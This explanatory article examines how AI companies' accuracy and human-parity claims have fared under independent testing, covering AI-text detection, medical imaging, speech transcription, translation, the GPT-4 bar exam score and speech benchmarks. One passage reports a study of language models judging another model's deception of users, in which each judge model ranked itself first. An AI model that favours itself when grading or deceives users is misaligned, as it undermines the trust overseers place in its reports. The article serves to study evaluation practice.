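# How AI companies' public accuracy claims have held up against independent measurement

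## What an accuracy claim says and what it takes to check one

Workado, an Arizona software company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited tests in which the model behind the detector identified about 53 percent of non-academic AI-written text.

An accuracy claim is a company's public statement that its product performs at a stated level, as well as people, or better than people. Companies that sell artificial intelligence often advertise with such claims. Some promise transcripts as accurate as a professional's, others cars that crash less than human drivers do, or software that reads scans better than radiologists. Human parity is the narrower claim that a system makes errors no more often than people doing the same task. A measurement is independent when the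 people who design, run and publish it neither work for the company nor take its money for the result. Independent measurements have supported some accuracy claims and contradicted others, and a reader has to know what the original figure meant to tell which claims held up.

### The parts of a claim

A claim that a product is "98 percent accurate" means that a given version of it did a given task on a fixed collection of examples (the test set), that somebody compared its answers with a list of right answers (the reference standard), and that a formula (the metric) turned the comparison into a percentage. A claim that compares the product with people adds a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. A careful reader will also want to know the statistical uncertainty and who ran the test. The percentage can change if any of these changes, even if the product's name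 stays the same.

Studies often omit the version of the software they tested, though it is easy to state. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 131 studies of 36 eye-imaging products approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Only 35 of the studies reported the software version. Readers of the other 96 cannot tell whether the software now on sale is the software that was tested.

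The reference standard matters because it determines which answers count as correct. In medicine it may be a biopsy or the agreed opinion of several experts. Often the choice changes little. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled published tests and found that the products caught 92 percent of fractures where a group of experts had set the answers and 90 percent where researchers had used other methods. But 29 of the studies that Ong and colleagues found compared software with people and had no other reference standard. When the clinicians' own readings are the answer key, software can't score higher than the clinicians, even if it correctly reads images that they misread.

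Human baselines are less reliable than they appear, because they depend on testing conditions, such as time limits, that papers rarely report. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks (published test sets with a scoring rule) for models that answer questions about pictures. Fifty-two of the papers gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. The researchers also ran experiments with 153 participants and 960 questions. Participants got 81 percent right when they read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked. They got 67 percent right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before learning the question. Of 20 models, 13 scored above 67 percent and six scored above 81 percent.

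Ordinary test-design choices affected people's scores as much as limiting them to an 80-millisecond glimpse, an artificial condition that no company is likely to base a claim on. On a subset of the questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when they chose from the original answer options (up to five) instead of two, partly because a guess was less likely to be right. On one benchmark, V*, the published human score was 98.95 percent, but the highest Kang and colleagues measured was 60.6 percent, on a screen where people could not zoom in. They add that the published score was meant only to show that people could do the task. It shows that well enough, but it is a poor baseline for a claim that a model has overtaken people.

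*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how the human test differed from the AI's and how uncertain the human figure is.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare conditions

A single percentage also hides the difference between two kinds of error. A test for a disease can miss a sick person, and it can raise a false alarm about a healthy one. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the standard definitions:

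- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test catches: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

Most tests produce a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which it counts as a positive. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. Monaghan and colleagues show how large this tradeoff can be with a blood measure for prostate cancer. At one threshold, it had a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 16 percent. At a higher threshold, sensitivity fell to 72 percent and specificity rose to 57 percent. A company can raise either sensitivity or specificity by moving the threshold,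 so either figure is nearly useless without the other.

These measures are easy to confuse. The FTC press release on Workado calls 53 percent an accuracy rate, but that figure is the model's sensitivity. The model's best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia was 74.5 percent, still far below the 98 percent Workado claimed.

Positive predictive value depends on something that is not a property of the product at all, namely how common the condition is among the people who take the test:

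positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a product with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity and run it on 10,000 people.

| | Half have the disease | 5 in 1,000 have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct positive results | 4,500 | 45 |
| People without the disease | 5,000 | 9,950 |
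| False alarms | 500 | 995 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | about 4% |

The product has the same overall accuracy, 90 percent, in both columns. Yet nine in ten alarms are correct in the first population and only about 4 in 100 in the second. Overall accuracy is almost meaningless for a rare condition. A rule that declared all 10,000 people healthy would be 99.5 percent accurate in the second population but would miss everyone who has the condition.

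The right-hand column is close to real screening. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* reports that US physicians find a median of 4.4 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms. A test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people is a sensible way to measure sensitivity and specificity because it supplies enough cases of each, but it doesn't directly show what share of positive results will be correct in a screening clinic. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between populations, and statisticians usually treat them as fixed features of a test, though Monaghan and colleagues note that in practice the make-up of the population can change them too.

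### Counting rare events

Any percentage from a finite test set carries some uncertainty. A product that gets 90 of 100 examples right has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With the same score on 1,000 examples, the margin is about two points. Crash and death rates are harder to estimate because there may be few or no events to count over the entire exposure (the amount of use, such as miles driven).

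If events occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. Suppose people have a certain kind of accident once per million miles on average, and a machine is exactly as safe. Over half a million miles, the machine would have 0.5 accidents on average, and its chance of having none would be e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. That chance is still 37 percent over one million miles and doesn't fall to 5 percent until three million.

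The rule of three comes from that last number. Let p be the true chance of an event in each trial and n the number of trials. The expected number of events is np, and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is very nearly 3. So if no event occurs in n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Three hundred scans without a missed emergency are compatible with a miss rate of up to 1 in 100. By the same arithmetic, if people average one event over a given amount of exposure, a company's product must go through about three times that amount without an event before its record shows that it does better than people.

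Medical researchers face this problem whenever a drug trial finds no sign of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using the rule for samples of more than 30, and also considering how thoroughly the investigators looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long. No formula accounts for thoroughness, and a count of zero is very little evidence if the investigators did not look hard.

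Small counts above zero are nearly as hard to interpret. If a product has 10 accidents where people would have had 20, its maker can say it has "half as many". But the 95 percent Poisson interval around a count of 10 runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, so the product's true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths of the human rate, even if the human rate is known exactly.

### Who ran the test

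Independence comes in degrees.

| | Who collects the data | Who analyses them | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company test | The company | The company | Everything |
| Company-funded study | Researchers with company money | The same researchers | That the money did not shape the design or decide what came out |
| Outside re-analysis of company data | The company | Outsiders | That the company recorded and released every case |
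| Outside test on outside data | Outsiders | Outsiders | That the outsiders used the product properly |

Only the bottom row is independent measurement from start to finish. *FLARE-AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI in general between first-party evaluation, done in-house, second-party, done under contract, and third-party, done by people with no tie to the developer.

Much of the published evidence sits in the upper rows. Of the 131 eye-imaging studies, Ong and colleagues classed 50 as independent of the manufacturer; the other 81 had manufacturer funding, manufacturer employees among the authors, or both. Evidence that such ties inflate reported accuracy is mixed. In the fracture review, the four studies with industry funding had a pooled sensitivity of 94 percent, against 89 percent in the eleven without. Their specificity was lower, however, at 86 percent against 90, and the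 margins of error overlap. A lower alarm threshold would produce that pattern. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of four brands of stroke software, gives more cause for suspicion. For the newer task of spotting blockages in medium-sized brain vessels, the most favourable claims often came from manufacturers' own briefs and pilot studies, while independent head-to-head comparisons suggested that the brands perform about equally well.

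Outside evaluators have poorer access to a company's models than insiders do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that outside evaluations of the most advanced models typically happen when the company opts in or pays. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their labs with employee-like privileges, and by November Kalkar and colleagues were reporting tension over what those evaluators may publish. These evaluators may see far more than an outsider with an ordinary account, but be less free to discuss it.

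### How honest figures come to differ

A company's number and an outsider's commonly differ because the two tested different software, so a gap does not prove that anybody lied. The stroke review notes that a newer version has often replaced an algorithm by the time a study of it is published. The company can then truthfully say that its critics tested an old product, and the critics can answer that nobody outside the company has tested the new one. Even an identical model can behave differently after the company adds a filter or tool or changes a hidden instruction. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift, and it can make last month's audit out of date. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore tie every finding to a stated version, use and setting, and have evaluators check again after an update.

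Different data can produce an equally large gap. Workado's 98 percent figure came from academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. Testers can check for this problem through external validation, which means running the finished product on data from places, people or times that were not used to build it. A lower score on that data may mean only that the original test covered easier or more familiar material, not that it was rigged.

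The least visible cause is a different definition of an error. Speech recognition firms report a word error rate, which depends on whether a dropped "um" counts as a missing word. Chatbot errors are much more open to judgement. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used language models to judge whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had deceived the user in 120 conversations. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 80 percent of the conversations, xAI's Grok 4.3 passed 95 percent, and GPT-5.5, judging itself, passed 82 percent. Although Opus and GPT-5.5 had similar pass rates, they gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120 conversations.

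The choice of judge also changed which model came first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first of the three models. By comparison, when the researchers regenerated the conversations and changed nothing else, the pass rate stayed between 82 and 87 percent. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a difference between two systems should probably not settle a decision if reasonable changes in the method shift the results by more than that difference. It is fair to apply the same test to any lead over people that a company claims for its system.

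### Which claims outsiders check

The well-documented cases are not a random sample of accuracy claims, so the share that failed is not an estimate of how many claims are false. A claim is more likely to be audited if customers or competitors dispute it, and the FTC issues a complaint only when it has "reason to believe" that somebody has broken the law. Voluntary assessment selects in the opposite direction, because a company that expects to do badly has little reason to volunteer. As of late 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessment of the most advanced AI was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Attention is uneven even among approved medical products. Of the 36 in the eye-imaging review, one had 22 published studies behind it and seven had none.

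## Re-measuring the human side of the comparison

In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their speech recognition software transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. They based this on a comparison of the software's error rate with a human error rate, which IBM measured again within five months. Outsiders can run this kind of check without access to the product, since they need only the test set and some competent people. Such a check shows whether the human figure was fair, but not how well the product works in use.

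### Scoring a transcript

Researchers line a transcript up with a reference transcript and count the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I). N is the number of words in the reference:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose somebody says "so I was going to call her back on Tuesday", which is ten words.

| Spoken | so | I | was | going | to | call | her | back | on | – | Tuesday |
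|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | so | – | was | going | to | call | him | back | on | a | Tuesday |

The transcript has one deletion, one substitution and one insertion, so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent. All three errors count equally, although only "him" would mislead a reader. If the transcriber had also typed "gonna" for "going to", exact word matching would add a substitution and a deletion, raising the rate to 50 percent. Researchers therefore agree on rules for treating such variants as the same before counting errors.

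The reference transcripts used for scoring are also made by people, who make mistakes. *Human parity in conversational speech recognition*, a 2016 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, praised Microsoft's result, and a reader soon asked who had made the perfect transcript if professionals get 5.9 percent of words wrong. Nobody had, because conversational speech has no objective right answer apart from what human transcribers write down, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes recordings for speech research. In that study, even very careful transcripts of telephone calls had error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent, and 95 percent of the discrepancies between transcribers were judgement calls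 about contractions, unclear speech or false starts. Quick transcripts had an error rate of 9.6 percent.

### Microsoft's claim and IBM's answer

Microsoft's test used recordings that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assembled in 2000. They come in two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, which makes the speech less formal and harder to follow.

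Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4 percent for such calls, but the figure traced back to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the rate for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a large transcription vendor, where one worker typed out the audio and a second listened and corrected the text. One week the researchers included the NIST recordings without telling the vendor. Nobody compared several versions or settled disagreements. The workers heard the audio as the software received it, in short, separate snippets from one side of the call.

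The vendor's transcripts had error rates of 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.8 and 11.0 percent for the software. The 0.1-point difference on Switchboard is about 21 words, and neither difference was statistically significant. "Parity" was therefore an accurate word for what Microsoft had measured, although the paper's abstract describes the system as slightly better than people.

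IBM, which had a competing system, doubted the human figures. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had the transcription company Appen pick three transcribers with good records on earlier projects and train them in the LDC's transcription rules. Each transcribed the whole test independently, listening to the audio three or four times and spending 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech. A senior transcriber then checked all three versions.

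| Word error rate, percent | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, 2016 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM used the best transcriber's error rates, 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, as its human figures. This slightly favors the humans, because IBM chose the best transcriber after scoring all three. The three checked transcripts average 5.3 and 7.4 percent.

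The choice of transcriber affects the comparison on Switchboard, where Microsoft's 5.8 percent error rate is within a point of all of these scores and beats the 6.1 percent that IBM's first transcriber scored before the check. It doesn't change the result on CallHome, where even the worst unchecked transcript had an error rate of 8.7 percent, well below the software's 11.0 percent. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream" for IBM's own system too, so their verdict is hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint.

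The CallHome gap came mostly from omitted words. Microsoft's vendor left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. One reason was probably that IBM's transcriber took more care. Stolcke and Droppo, two members of the Microsoft team, say in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that context may have been another. They had learned from the IBM team that its transcribers could listen to entire conversations, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. In that respect, IBM's conditions seem closer to a normal transcription job, because customers would usually send the whole call.

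### Microsoft's defence

Stolcke and Droppo acknowledge that people can transcribe more accurately than the vendor did. They write that they wanted a benchmark for ordinary, high-volume professional transcription. They add that IBM's figure is not a limit either, because the human error rate would fall again if a company hired still more transcribers or let them confer. Any comparison with human accuracy therefore depends on a judgment about how much human effort is fair.

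This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, which was the right comparison for a company choosing between the software and that particular vendor. It is a weaker defence of the phrase "human parity", which most people would take to mean matching what a competent person can do.

Later evidence supports the point about effort. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) bought transcripts of the Switchboard recordings from commercial services. One company sold two services, either of which it could truthfully call professional human transcription. Its verbatim service cost $2.75 a minute and had an error rate of 4.3 percent. Its "first draft" service cost 79 cents a minute and had an error rate of 13.0 percent, mostly because the transcribers left words out. The draft did not label the speakers, so the researchers had to score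 it slightly differently.

Microsoft did not contest IBM's stricter figure. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported a 5.1 percent error rate on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber, and left CallHome to future work. Microsoft's announcement adopted 5.1 percent as the human standard and listed problems that remained open, including noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech, and languages with little training data. After ten months of further work, Microsoft could thus support its Switchboard claim against the stricter baseline, but it did not then renew its CallHome claim, which had failed against that baseline.

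IBM had raised another objection to the Switchboard test. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the recordings that companies use to train their systems, and software can memorise a voice. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped Microsoft. The software's error rate was 5.9 percent on the familiar speakers and 7.5 percent on the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had no such training, showed a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0 and 7.7 percent. The four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand, though four is a very small sample.

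By 2022 the software had a clear lead over human transcribers on Switchboard. Faria and colleagues, who work for the speech technology firm Mod9, hired a linguist to correct NIST's reference transcript. Most of the corrections restored contractions such as "I'm", which a script had expanded to "I am" throughout. The linguist could consult transcripts from the human transcription services but not from the software. Against the corrected reference, a newer IBM research system had an error rate of 2.3 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the best human service. IBM's system received the recordings already cut into utterances, and its developers had tuned it on the test set. This gave it an advantage, but it is unclear how large.

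### Different mistakes behind the same total

Two transcripts with the same error rate can contain quite different errors. Stolcke and Droppo compared the 2016 human and software transcripts and found that their errors were mostly similar. Speakers who were hard for people to transcribe tended to be hard for the software too, with correlations of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. People and software both made errors most often on short words such as "a", "and" and "I".

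The one clear exception was that the software often mistook a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh". It did so 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, compared with four and five times for people. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people keep these sounds apart because "uh" signals the other person to wait and "uh-huh" signals them to go on. The 2016 paper attributes the software's confusion to the hastily made transcripts used for training, which treated the two sounds inconsistently.

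The two researchers also ran an informal game at a speech conference. Players saw the reference transcript next to the human and machine versions and tried to pick the human one. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53 percent, which is consistent with guessing.

Linguists at the University of Washington later found in the same transcripts that people tend to leave words out, whereas software tends to put down wrong ones, a difference these comparisons had missed (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*). On CallHome the software omitted 49 percent fewer words than people did, but it was 80 percent more likely to misrecognise content words (mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives). The human transcribers missed more than 13 percent of conversational words such as "um", "yeah" and "well". Somebody reading minutes of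 a meeting loses nothing if a "yeah" is missing but can be seriously misled by a wrong noun, so the human transcript may well be more useful at the same error rate.

Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce Microsoft's published error rates, even with the company's own transcripts, because Microsoft had not described its clean-up rules in enough detail. Using their own rules, they measured error rates on Switchboard of 7.0 percent for people and 6.9 percent for the software. The two rates were still nearly equal, but each was more than a percentage point higher than the one Microsoft had published. An error rate from one paper is therefore hard to compare with a human baseline from another, even when both papers use the same recordings.

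### Translation, one sentence at a time

In March 2018 Microsoft made a similar claim about translating news from Chinese into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences from 0 to 100 on how well they conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5. The paper defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of a system's translations and those of human translations.

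Under this definition, the worse the raters are at telling good translations from bad, the easier parity becomes. However, Microsoft's team took more care than it had to. The conference that supplied the test set had its own human translation, which scored only 62.1. Microsoft could have claimed an outright win by using that as the baseline, but the team commissioned a better one. It also warned that the result might not carry over to other languages or subjects, and it released its data, which let two groups of university researchers test the claim within months.

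In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and the human one.

| Which version better conveys the meaning? | Machine | Tie | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The difference was not significant when the translators rated single sentences, so Microsoft's result held up even with professional raters. When they rated whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. One six-sentence article about a phone app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translated each sentence separately and called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would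 think there were three apps.

The parity result also depended on what the raters were asked to judge, not just on the length of the text. Other professionals, who judged only the quality of the English without seeing the Chinese, preferred the human version even when they compared one sentence at a time.

The second group, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set were originally written in English. They had been translated into Chinese for the conference, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In a new evaluation by five raters, the human version was significantly better on sentences first written in Chinese. On the others, the machine scored slightly higher, but the difference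 was not significant.

Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings. When they kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher there too. This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim, because it relies on the same crowd workers' scores that Microsoft had used to support it.

The raters' expertise also mattered. The two professional translators in the new evaluation saw a much wider gap between human and machine translation than the three bilingual researchers did, and they agreed with each other more often. With only five raters, this evidence is suggestive at best.

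The two groups later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that the parity finding was due to weaknesses in the design of the evaluation, and reported that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine translations. They also noted that Microsoft's design was standard practice in the field. Researchers had developed that practice to rank machines against each other, at a time when no machine was close enough to a professional for the flaws to matter.

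### The bar exam percentile

A percentile depends on which people are in the comparison group. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model had scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam (Tech Brew, 2024). The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* put the highest passing mark in any state at 273, so GPT-4's score of 297 was a clear pass.

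The score's percentile depends on which group of test-takers it is compared with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that a score of 297 is close to the 90th percentile among people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score well below test-takers in general. Martínez also estimated the score's percentile in other groups.

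| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | – |
| July test-takers | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

The figures for first-time takers and for those who passed depend on statistical assumptions, which Martínez describes as conservative. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first reported the score reject the conclusion. Quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argued that GPT-4 is most fairly compared with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the point is to compare it with lawyers.

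Most readers wanted to know whether the model could do a lawyer's work, and the second choice suits that question. Compared with that group, GPT-4 was about average overall, but roughly 85 percent of the group wrote better essays. Writing is a larger part of legal practice than answering multiple-choice questions, so the essay result deserved more attention than it got. Even so, any exam result is weak evidence of how a model would handle a client's case.

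### Doctors without their usual aids

The human baseline in a more recent Microsoft claim is easy to question. In June 2025 the company's researchers published *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which describes MAI-DxO, a program that guides a language model through a diagnosis step by step. They tested it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program started with a short summary of each case and had to ask for more details and order tests, each at a price. With OpenAI's o3 model, it reached the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, or 85.5 percent in its most accurate setting, which cost more. Practising doctors averaged 20 percent.

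The 21 doctors were generalists, and they worked without search engines, language models, textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft disclosed these restrictions and said it wanted to compare the program with unaided human performance. Forbidding searches also had a practical purpose, because the journal had already published the answers. But a family doctor with a puzzling case would normally look things up and then refer the patient to a specialist. The 20 percent figure describes how generalists did alone and from memory on cases the journal published because they are hard.

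Outsiders could correct this baseline, as IBM did with Microsoft's transcription figure, by giving unpublished cases to specialists who can consult reference works and colleagues. The program's lead would probably shrink, but it is large and might not disappear. This fairer comparison would still leave out ordinary patients, most of whom have nothing rare. A program that is good at finding rare diseases could order many unnecessary tests for them.

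## Testing speech recognition on new recordings

Microsoft and IBM disagreed over whether speech recognition had matched human accuracy on telephone calls that researchers had shared since 2000. A customer needs to know how a product handles recordings its developers have never seen. Outsiders can test this without the company's help by collecting fresh recordings, having careful listeners transcribe them, running the audio through products on sale and counting the word errors. They seldom score a second group of people on the same recordings, so most of these tests measure a product's accuracy without showing whether a person would do better.

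### Products on sale against published scores

In an early test of this kind, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues ran three commercial systems on 50 real call-centre calls (*WER we are and WER we think we are*, 2020). The calls contained 2.2 hours of speech, which two professionals had transcribed. The team also ran the systems on the two sets of calls that Microsoft and IBM had used.

| Word error rate, percent | Call-centre calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
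|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Product 2 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 18.6 |
| Product 3 | 16.5 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Best published research system | – | about 5 | about 9 |
| IBM's best human transcriber, 2017 | – | 5.1 | 6.8 |

On the same old recordings, the products made about twice as many errors as the best research systems. Szymański and colleagues offer two reasons. Researchers usually cut the audio into separate utterances beforehand and prepare the software for the kind of talk in the test, while these products were given five-minute stretches and had to handle any subject. A company's research result may therefore be weak evidence of how accurate its product is. The real calls were barely harder than CallHome, so the products' error rates on those old recordings of friends and relatives were a fair guide to their error rates on real calls.

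Most of the researchers worked for Avaya, which sells call-centre systems. For legal reasons, they did not publish the calls or name the products, so nobody else can repeat the test and the vendors could not respond to the results.

In the same year, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They used 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched by age and gender. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, and all five systems showed a large gap that a single average across all speakers would have hidden.

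### Whisper and words nobody spoke

OpenAI made a broader claim in 2022, when it released a speech recognition model called Whisper. Radford, Kim and colleagues wrote in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that its models approach people's accuracy and robustness, which is a weaker claim than parity. A robust model stays accurate on recordings unlike those in its training data.

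Two years later Koenecke, Choi and colleagues reported a different kind of failure in *Careless Whisper*. Roughly 1 percent of the transcripts they checked contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. The two findings are compatible because an invented sentence in one transcript out of a hundred hardly changes an average error rate, though it could matter a great deal to the person quoted.

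OpenAI later added settings to curb the problem, though users have to know to turn them on. Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, tested these settings on nearly ten hours of audio from an archive of poetry readings and discussions. Without them, Whisper's default model wrote 1,601 extra words after the recordings had ended, including the sentence "It's going to be better to touch the electronics barge." With two of the settings switched on, the model added nothing after the end, and its overall error rate fell from 11.2 to 9.5 percent.

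Speech recognition software that has been adapted to invent less text can still guess at unintelligible speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) used a version of Whisper that its developers had adapted in this way, on recordings containing 69 passages that the researchers themselves could not make out. The software wrote something for 57 of them and skipped the other 12, without warning in either case, whereas a human transcriber can type "[unintelligible]".

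### Public test recordings and hidden ones

The PennSound test compared eight systems. Rev.ai had the lowest error rate, at 9.0 percent, and IBM the highest, at 14.4 percent. The other six were between 9.5 and 11.0 percent, and Wright and colleagues consider the differences too small for most users to notice. Error rates varied much more between recordings than between systems. On one clear reading, four systems had error rates below 4 percent. On a recording in which two people took turns and talked over each other, Rev.ai's rate was 21.5 percent and IBM's was 30.4 percent.

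The most widely used comparison is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face runs. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leaderboard covered 86 systems in March 2026. The best average error rate was 5.42 percent on clips shorter than 30 seconds and 7.32 percent on longer recordings. Cohere's system, which had the lowest error rate on short clips, had a rate of 9.73 percent on long ones. Harrington and colleagues give a more recent best average of about 4.4 percent, with about 2 percent on read speech and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech.

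The leaderboard is only partly independent. Developers can submit the scripts that test their models, and three of the nine people who wrote the paper about it worked for Nvidia, which supplied 18 of the 86 models. However, Hugging Face reruns each submission, and the scripts are public, so a rival could expose any favouritism.

A bigger weakness is that the main test recordings are public too, so developers can train on them or tune their models to them. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, looked for signs of this in 11 models from the leaderboard. They silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether the models wrote the missing words anyway. They also used speeches from the European Parliament whose official transcripts contain errors. Models tuned to the test often reproduced the errors instead of what the speaker had said. Some of these models transcribed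 the words correctly when a generic synthetic voice spoke them, which suggests they had memorised the original recordings.

Most of the 11 models, including several near the top of the leaderboard, showed signs of tuning in at least one check. The researchers work for Hume AI, which develops voice AI, and describe these results as preliminary. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird's *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* warns that scores can rise because models have learned the patterns of a particular test. Hugging Face evidently shares this concern, as one of its researchers wrote the paper with researchers from Hume.

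Hidden recordings are the obvious remedy, and the leaderboard now has some. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced about 30 hours of private audio in May, with scripted and conversational speech in several accents. It came from DataoceanAI and from Appen, the company that had supplied IBM's transcribers in 2017. Hugging Face leaves this audio out of the default average because both suppliers also sell training data to speech companies, and a model trained on similar recordings from them might have an advantage. Visitors can switch the audio on to see its effect on the ranking, but the 4.4 percent figure is a default average, so it comes from recordings that any developer could have studied.

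### Accents, noise and whispering

For their own test, Ayllon and colleagues collected about 17 hours of English speech that developers had not seen. At least three people corrected a draft transcript of each clip and then resolved their disagreements. The researchers ran 40 systems and scored them by the leaderboard's rules.

| Type of speech | Word error rate of the ten leading systems, percent |
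|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.4–7.0 |
| English as a second language, such as Indian or Nigerian English | 6.6–13.0 |
| Conversation | 6.5–8.8 |
| Speech over music | 2.6–4.0 |
| Speech over noise, such as traffic or a crowd | 12.5–19.5 |

Accents and noise caused the most difficulty, and music caused almost none. The systems had more trouble with happy, excited speech than with angry or frightened speech. The accent figures come from only about an hour of audio, so small differences between systems mean little, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance because nearly all the leading systems show it.

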